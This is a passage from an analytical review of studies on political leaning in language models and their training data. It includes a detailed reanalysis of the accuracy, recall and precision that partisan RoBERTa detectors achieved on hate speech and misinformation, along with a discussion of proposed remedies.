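| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Later training of OLMo 3 on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Later training of OLMo 3 on preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Most documents were neutral, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The real imbalance may be larger, because the labelling models missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones.

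The researchers then compared the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. For each issue, they calculated how far the documents supported or opposed a policy, and measured the model's stance with the 239 voting-advice statements from *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*. The average correlation between the two was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. For Pythia, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

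That association is strong, but it is weak evidence of cause. Each correlation rests on only eight points, and for Falcon 2 the plausible range is 0.46 to 0.98. The stances in the four pretraining datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's answers would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say their results do not show that changing the data would change the model.

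The left-leaning web data is consistent with half of the 2023 guess, but the study did not compare web text with books. RoBERTa does not fit the book explanation well. It started at 2.97 on the authoritarian side, even though most of its training data was news and other web text, as Liu, Ott and colleagues reported when they introduced the model.

Human feedback is a more likely explanation for the political positions of the newer chatbots, although it cannot explain that of GPT-2, which was trained without it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested three models before and after the training that turns a base model into a chatbot, using questions from a large survey of American voters. On the study's scale for 2022, strong Democrats average about -3 and strong Republicans about 4. The base versions of Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 scored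 near the centre, and the base version of Llama 3.1 scored -1.73. After the additional training, all three scored about -2.75. Across the 2022 and 2024 surveys, the models shifted left by 1.0 to 3.4 points.

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that pretraining data is not the main source of the leaning, and that later training creates or greatly strengthens it. However, a base model may score near the centre because it answers inconsistently. The three base models gave mostly the same answers when the researchers swapped the order of the options, so they were not answering at random, but their answers were a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative positions.

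The OLMo 3 results suggest that the two accounts could be compatible. The base model already leaned the same way as the later versions on the eight issues, but more weakly, and on two of them its stance was not statistically significant. Pretraining may therefore set the direction of a model's political lean, while later training may make its answers firmer and more consistent. The later training data contained fewer political documents, but those leaned further left. OLMo 3 is the only one of the three families for which researchers could examine every stage, so this may not hold for other models.

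Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, reports a different effect of later training. Tam had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 complete 84 sentence openings before and after that training. The base model's partisan slant varied with the opening. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The chat version gave balanced summaries of both topics. Tam argues that the left-wing leaning in other studies may come partly from questionnaires that force a model to choose. That can't be the whole explanation, because *IssueBench* also found one-sided answers to ordinary writing requests.

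Tam's base-model results suggest one way to interpret the 2023 experiment. RoBERTa and GPT-2 are base models, so they too may have contained many political voices rather than one settled leaning. On this reading, the score of 2.97 describes the voice that a particular prompt brought out of RoBERTa, and training on left-wing Reddit posts made a different voice more likely.

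## Did the shifted models judge hate speech and misinformation unfairly?

Feng and colleagues compared detectors built on the original RoBERTa and on its four partisan versions, using both versions of the hate-speech collection and 5,911 misinformation items. The overall balanced accuracy, in percent, was:

| Detector built on | Hate speech (ten groups) | Hate speech (three categories) | Misinformation |
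|---|---|---|---|
| Original RoBERTa | 88.74 | 90.26 | 88.80 |
| Left news | 88.75 | 90.19 | 88.61 |
| Left Reddit | 88.78 | 89.95 | 87.84 |
| Right news | 88.45 | 89.30 | 86.51 |
| Right Reddit | 88.34 | 89.87 | 86.01 |

The best and worst detectors are less than a point apart on hate speech and 2.8 points apart on misinformation, a gap of roughly 165 wrong answers in the misinformation test set. All four partisan versions scored below the original on misinformation, three of them significantly. Extra training may itself have reduced accuracy somewhat, though it is hard to be sure without a centre-trained detector. Extra training alone can't explain why the left-trained versions beat the right-trained ones by about two points, whether they were trained on news or Reddit. However, Feng and colleagues tested each version only against the original, not left against right.

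### Hate against ten groups

The paper's main claim about fairness is that left-trained detectors do better on hate against minority groups, and right-trained ones on hate against dominant groups. The table shows the share of posts each detector judged correctly. The paper calls this only "performance", but its precision and recall figures show that it is accuracy. The post counts come from Yoder and colleagues.

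| Target group | Test posts | Left news | Right news | Left Reddit | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 11,776 | 89.93 | 88.81 | 89.84 | 88.03 |
| Muslims and Arabs | 9,136 | 89.98 | 88.68 | 89.90 | 89.26 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 7,000 | 90.19 | 88.91 | 89.96 | 88.43 |
| Jews | 3,400 | 89.85 | 89.74 | 89.50 | 89.00 |
| Asian people | 5,312 | 91.55 | 90.62 | 90.66 | 89.72 |
| Latinx people | 4,688 | 91.28 | 89.97 | 91.15 | 89.31 |
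| Women | 18,624 | 86.81 | 86.44 | 87.42 | 86.03 |
| Christians | 1,224 | 87.82 | 89.62 | 87.65 | 87.65 |
| Men | 1,232 | 85.63 | 86.93 | 86.20 | 83.69 |
| White people | 1,560 | 86.22 | 86.35 | 85.13 | 86.86 |

The two news detectors fit the claim for all ten groups. The left one does better on the first seven and the right one on the last three. The Reddit detectors fit it for the first seven groups, but in the last three, the right one beats the left one only on hate against white people. They tie on Christians, and the right one has the worst score of all four detectors on hate against men.

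Most of these differences are between one and two points, and the results for dominant groups rest on few posts. The right-news detector's lead on white people is two posts out of 1,560, and its lead on men is 16 out of 1,232. The left-news detector's lead on Black people is about 130 posts out of 11,776, which is harder to attribute to chance. Feng and colleagues report no significance tests for individual groups.

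The comparison also leaves out the original RoBERTa, so readers cannot tell whether partisan training made a detector better or worse for any group. The differences between groups are larger than those between detectors. For example, the left-news detector judged 91.55 percent of posts correctly in the Asian set but only 85.63 percent in the men's set. A shortage of training examples might explain the low scores for men, but not the low scores for women, who have more examples than any other group.

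### Missed abuse and false alarms

The paper's appendix separates missed abuse from false alarms by giving precision and recall for each group. Suppose each detector reads 1,000 posts from the set for Black people, 300 of them hateful. The appendix figures imply these errors:

| Detector | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left news | 46 | 54 | 100 |
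| Right news | 44 | 67 | 111 |
| Left Reddit | 39 | 62 | 101 |
| Right Reddit | 38 | 81 | 119 |

The left-news detector has a recall of 84.67 percent, so it catches 254 of the 300 hateful posts. Its precision is 82.44 percent, which is the share of flagged posts that are hateful. It therefore flags 308 posts, 54 of which are not hateful.

The right-trained detectors missed slightly *less* hate against Black people than their left-trained counterparts. They scored worse overall because they flagged more harmless posts.

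The same is true of most minority groups. A left-trained and a right-trained detector can be compared on seven groups in each of two media, which makes 14 comparisons. The right-trained detector had higher recall in 11, equal recall in one and lower recall in two, while the left-trained detector had higher precision in all 14. Feng and colleagues state that left-leaning models perform better on hate against minorities. This is correct for accuracy, but a reader could easily take it to mean that these models catch more of the abuse, when they catch less in most of the comparisons.

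Hate against white people shows the reverse. The right-Reddit detector was more accurate than the left-Reddit detector only because it raised fewer false alarms; it caught 73 percent of the hateful posts, compared with 76 percent for the left-Reddit detector. The best support for the paper's claim comes from hate against Christians, where the right-news detector caught 82 percent of hateful posts and the left-news detector caught 74 percent, a difference of about 27 posts, with almost equal precision.

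Some of these gaps might disappear with a different cut-off, the score above which a detector flags a post. Raising the cut-off usually produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Feng and colleagues report results at only one cut-off per detector. A higher one could bring the right-trained detectors' precision closer to that of the left-trained ones, while lowering their recall. Changing the cut-off is less likely to close the gap on hate against men, where right Reddit had both lower precision and lower recall than left Reddit.

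### What counted as misinformation

Feng and colleagues credit their misinformation data to a 2017 dataset of PolitiFact claims, but the examples in their appendix are excerpts from longer articles. Their data has 29,556 items, exactly as many as the collection Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues built in *DeClarE* (2018) to test a system that checks claims against web evidence, so the two are almost certainly the same.

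Popat and colleagues started with 3,568 claims that PolitiFact had rated. They counted "true", "mostly true" and "half true" as true and the other ratings as false. They entered each claim into a search engine, took up to 30 results, and kept the 100 words of each article that best matched the claim. Each excerpt got its claim's label, even if the article disputed the claim.

An accurate article can therefore carry the label "false". One excerpt in the 2023 paper reports that crime in large American cities had been falling for two decades, then quotes Donald Trump saying that it was reaching record levels. The excerpt corrects Trump but is labeled "fake". Feng and colleagues present the right-trained detectors' answer, "true", as an error and as evidence of a double standard. A high score on CNN items thus shows that a detector is good at guessing how PolitiFact rated the claim that led to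 the excerpt, not that it is good at spotting false reporting by CNN.

Popat and colleagues' best system reached an F1 score of 0.68 on the PolitiFact claims, while the original RoBERTa reached 0.88 on the excerpts. RoBERTa is a stronger model, but it may also have had an easier test. There are about eight excerpts per claim, and Feng and colleagues do not say whether they kept excerpts about the same claim together when they divided the data. If they split these excerpts up, a detector could have recognised many test claims from its training examples.

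### Ten news outlets

Feng and colleagues report that left-trained detectors are stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and that right-trained detectors show the opposite pattern. They give percentages for five outlets on each side. Because the numbers of items are small, it is possible to work back from the percentages to the counts:

| Detector | Left outlets: correct (of 607) | Left outlets: false items caught (of 264) | Right outlets: correct (of 222) | Right outlets: false items caught (of 111) |
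|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left news | 531 | 214 | 203 | 102 |
| Right news | 538 | 218 | 195 | 96 |
| Left Reddit | 524 | 209 | 199 | 96 |
| Right Reddit | 537 | 209 | 201 | 98 |

The news detectors follow the claimed pattern, but the differences are only four to eight items in each column. The Reddit detectors mostly do not follow it: the left and right Reddit detectors caught the same number of false items from left outlets, and the right one caught two more false items from right outlets than the left one did.

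Results for single outlets are weaker still. The *National Review* contributed 27 items, nine of them labelled false, and every detector caught all nine. Precision is calculated from between 10 and 78 flagged items, depending on the outlet and the detector. The most striking difference is for *Breitbart*, where the left news detector caught 22 of 23 false items and the left Reddit detector caught 16, but both detectors had left-wing training.

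The ten outlets account for only 829 of the 5,911 test items. Right Reddit has the most correct answers on those 829 but the lowest score on the whole test set. Its low overall score must therefore come from items by other sources, which the paper doesn't break down.

### Does bias carry over from a model to its tasks?

Earlier research gave reason to doubt that bias measured inside a model predicts how the model behaves in use. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues studied word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. If the list for "she" is closer to the list for "housekeeper" than the list for "he" is, the embeddings contain a stereotype. The researchers made such biases stronger or weaker, built a new application on each altered set of embeddings,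 and measured whether its precision and recall differed between groups.

They did this for hundreds of models in English and Spanish, used for detecting hate speech and working out whom a pronoun refers to. The two kinds of bias rose and fell together in a few conditions, but in most they were uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

One possible reason is that the two measurements used different words and so captured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reports a reanalysis using the same words for both measurements. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but remained weak or absent for hate speech, the task most relevant here.

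Steed and colleagues had found that altering RoBERTa's stereotypes barely changed the finished classifiers. They also estimated how much pretraining and fine-tuning each contributed. In their toxicity task, a 10 percent increase in the share of toxic comments among the fine-tuning comments that mentioned a group went with a 6.3 percent higher rate of false alarms for that group. A large increase in the pretrained model's negative associations with the group went with a 3.7 percent rise. Pretraining therefore had some influence, but less than the fine-tuning data.

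More recent work on generative models suggests the opposite. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied models that users adapt with written instructions instead of fine-tuning. They measured how often each model linked "he" or "she" with 40 occupations, before and after adding instructions. The before and after results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models. This makes sense, because instructions leave the model's internal numbers unchanged, while fine-tuning can change them. The correlation was at least 0.69 for religion and at least 0.42 for nationality. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), researchers increasingly treat bias as a group of measurements that depend on context, not as one quantity.

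In their 2023 experiment, Feng and colleagues changed the pretraining text itself and then found differences in the detectors, which most of this work does not do. But their results don't show that a larger political shift produces a larger change in a detector. Left Reddit caused the biggest political shift they report, yet the resulting detector's overall hate-speech score was within 0.04 points of the original's on the ten-group data.

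### Political leaning in newer moderation models

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on newer models, using 10,000 posts from the same hate-speech collection. They told each model to answer as an invented person rather than training it further. To choose the personas, they had the models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 candidates, then picked 400 with extreme positions for each model.

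Overall accuracy again hardly changed. Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 80.8 percent without a persona and an average of 81.3 percent with one. But the balance of errors shifted. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 caught 83.5 percent of hateful posts with left-libertarian personas, compared with 73.8 percent with right-authoritarian ones. Its precision was slightly lower with the left-libertarian personas, at 49.5 percent compared with 51.1 percent.

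Here the left-leaning versions were mostly stricter, while in the 2023 appendix the right-trained detectors flagged more posts in the minority sets. There may be no general rule about which side's models are stricter. A persona prompts the model to imitate how a left-wing or right-wing person might judge a post. Extra pretraining gives no such cue and may change a detector simply by making certain words more familiar.

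Civelli and colleagues also tested the models on 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all of which human readers had labelled hateful. With left-wing personas, the larger Llama model flagged 61 percent of attacks on left-wingers and 63 percent of attacks on right-wingers. With right-wing personas, it flagged 41 percent of attacks on left-wingers and 76 percent of attacks on right-wingers. Qwen also tended to flag more attacks on its persona's own side, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama flagged more attacks on every group when given left-wing personas.

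These gaps of 13 to 20 points are much larger than those in the 2023 study. They come from deliberately extreme personas and openly political targets, so they show how far an instruction can push a moderator rather than how biased it is by default. Every post was hateful, so the test also can't measure false alarms.

### Filter the text, or keep it?

Developers could remove ordinary political writing from the training data to make detectors fairer, but Feng and colleagues warn that this risks censorship and the exclusion of some people from political life. Someone would have to decide which opinions count as biased, and a model trained without arguments about immigration might be poor at recognising hatred of immigrants. If the text is kept, though, the model can learn its imbalances. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should preserve a range of opinion in the data and deal with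 the effects later.

Changing the fine-tuning data isn't easy either, though it is an obvious alternative given how much that data matters in Steed and colleagues' results. When they gave each job in their occupation task equal numbers of men's and women's biographies, the pretrained RoBERTa's errors stayed almost the same.

Feng and colleagues propose two remedies of their own. The first is a *partisan ensemble*, which combines detectors with different political leanings into one decision. It improved balanced accuracy on every task:

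| Task | Best single partisan detector | Original RoBERTa | Partisan ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (ten groups) | 88.78 | 88.74 | 90.21 |
| Hate speech (three categories) | 90.19 | 90.26 | 91.84 |
| Misinformation | 88.61 | 88.80 | 90.88 |

These gains are larger than any single partisan corpus produced, but politics may have little to do with them. Combining detectors usually helps because two can outvote a third's mistake. If three detectors were each right 88 percent of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 96 percent of the time. Real detectors make many of the same mistakes, so combining them helps less. Feng and colleagues don't report how their ensemble compares with one made of several left-trained detectors or several copies of the original RoBERTa, so their results don't show that political variety helps.

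Feng and colleagues do not report the ensemble's results by target group or news outlet, so they show that it is more accurate but not that it is fairer. All four detectors caught between 71 and 77 percent of hate against men, compared with 87 to 88 percent of hate against Asian people. An ensemble would probably keep most of that gap, because voting can't correct a weakness that all its members share. It also takes more computation to run, and Feng and colleagues note that people may have to settle disagreements between its members.

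*Modular Pluralism* (2024), by the same authors and several colleagues, took the idea further. It pairs a large language model with a set of smaller ones, each trained on text from a different community. The large model can summarise the smaller models' comments, follow the one that suits a particular user, or combine their answers to reflect how opinion is divided. The aim had changed from building a more accurate detector to building a chatbot that represents more than one point of view.

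The second remedy is *strategic pretraining*, or choosing partisan text to suit the task. Feng and colleagues suggest that a detector for hate speech from white supremacists could benefit from extra training on text from communities that criticise white supremacy. They did not test this, and their dataset is poorly suited to testing it because it records whom a post attacks but not the writer's politics.

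To support this, Feng and colleagues say right-leaning training makes a model better at identifying factual inconsistencies in the *New York Times*, but their figures offer little evidence of that. The left-news and right-news detectors each caught 48 of the 62 *Times* items labelled false, while the left-Reddit detector caught 46 and the right-Reddit detector 45. The right-trained detectors scored higher on the *Times* only because they wrongly flagged fewer of its true items.
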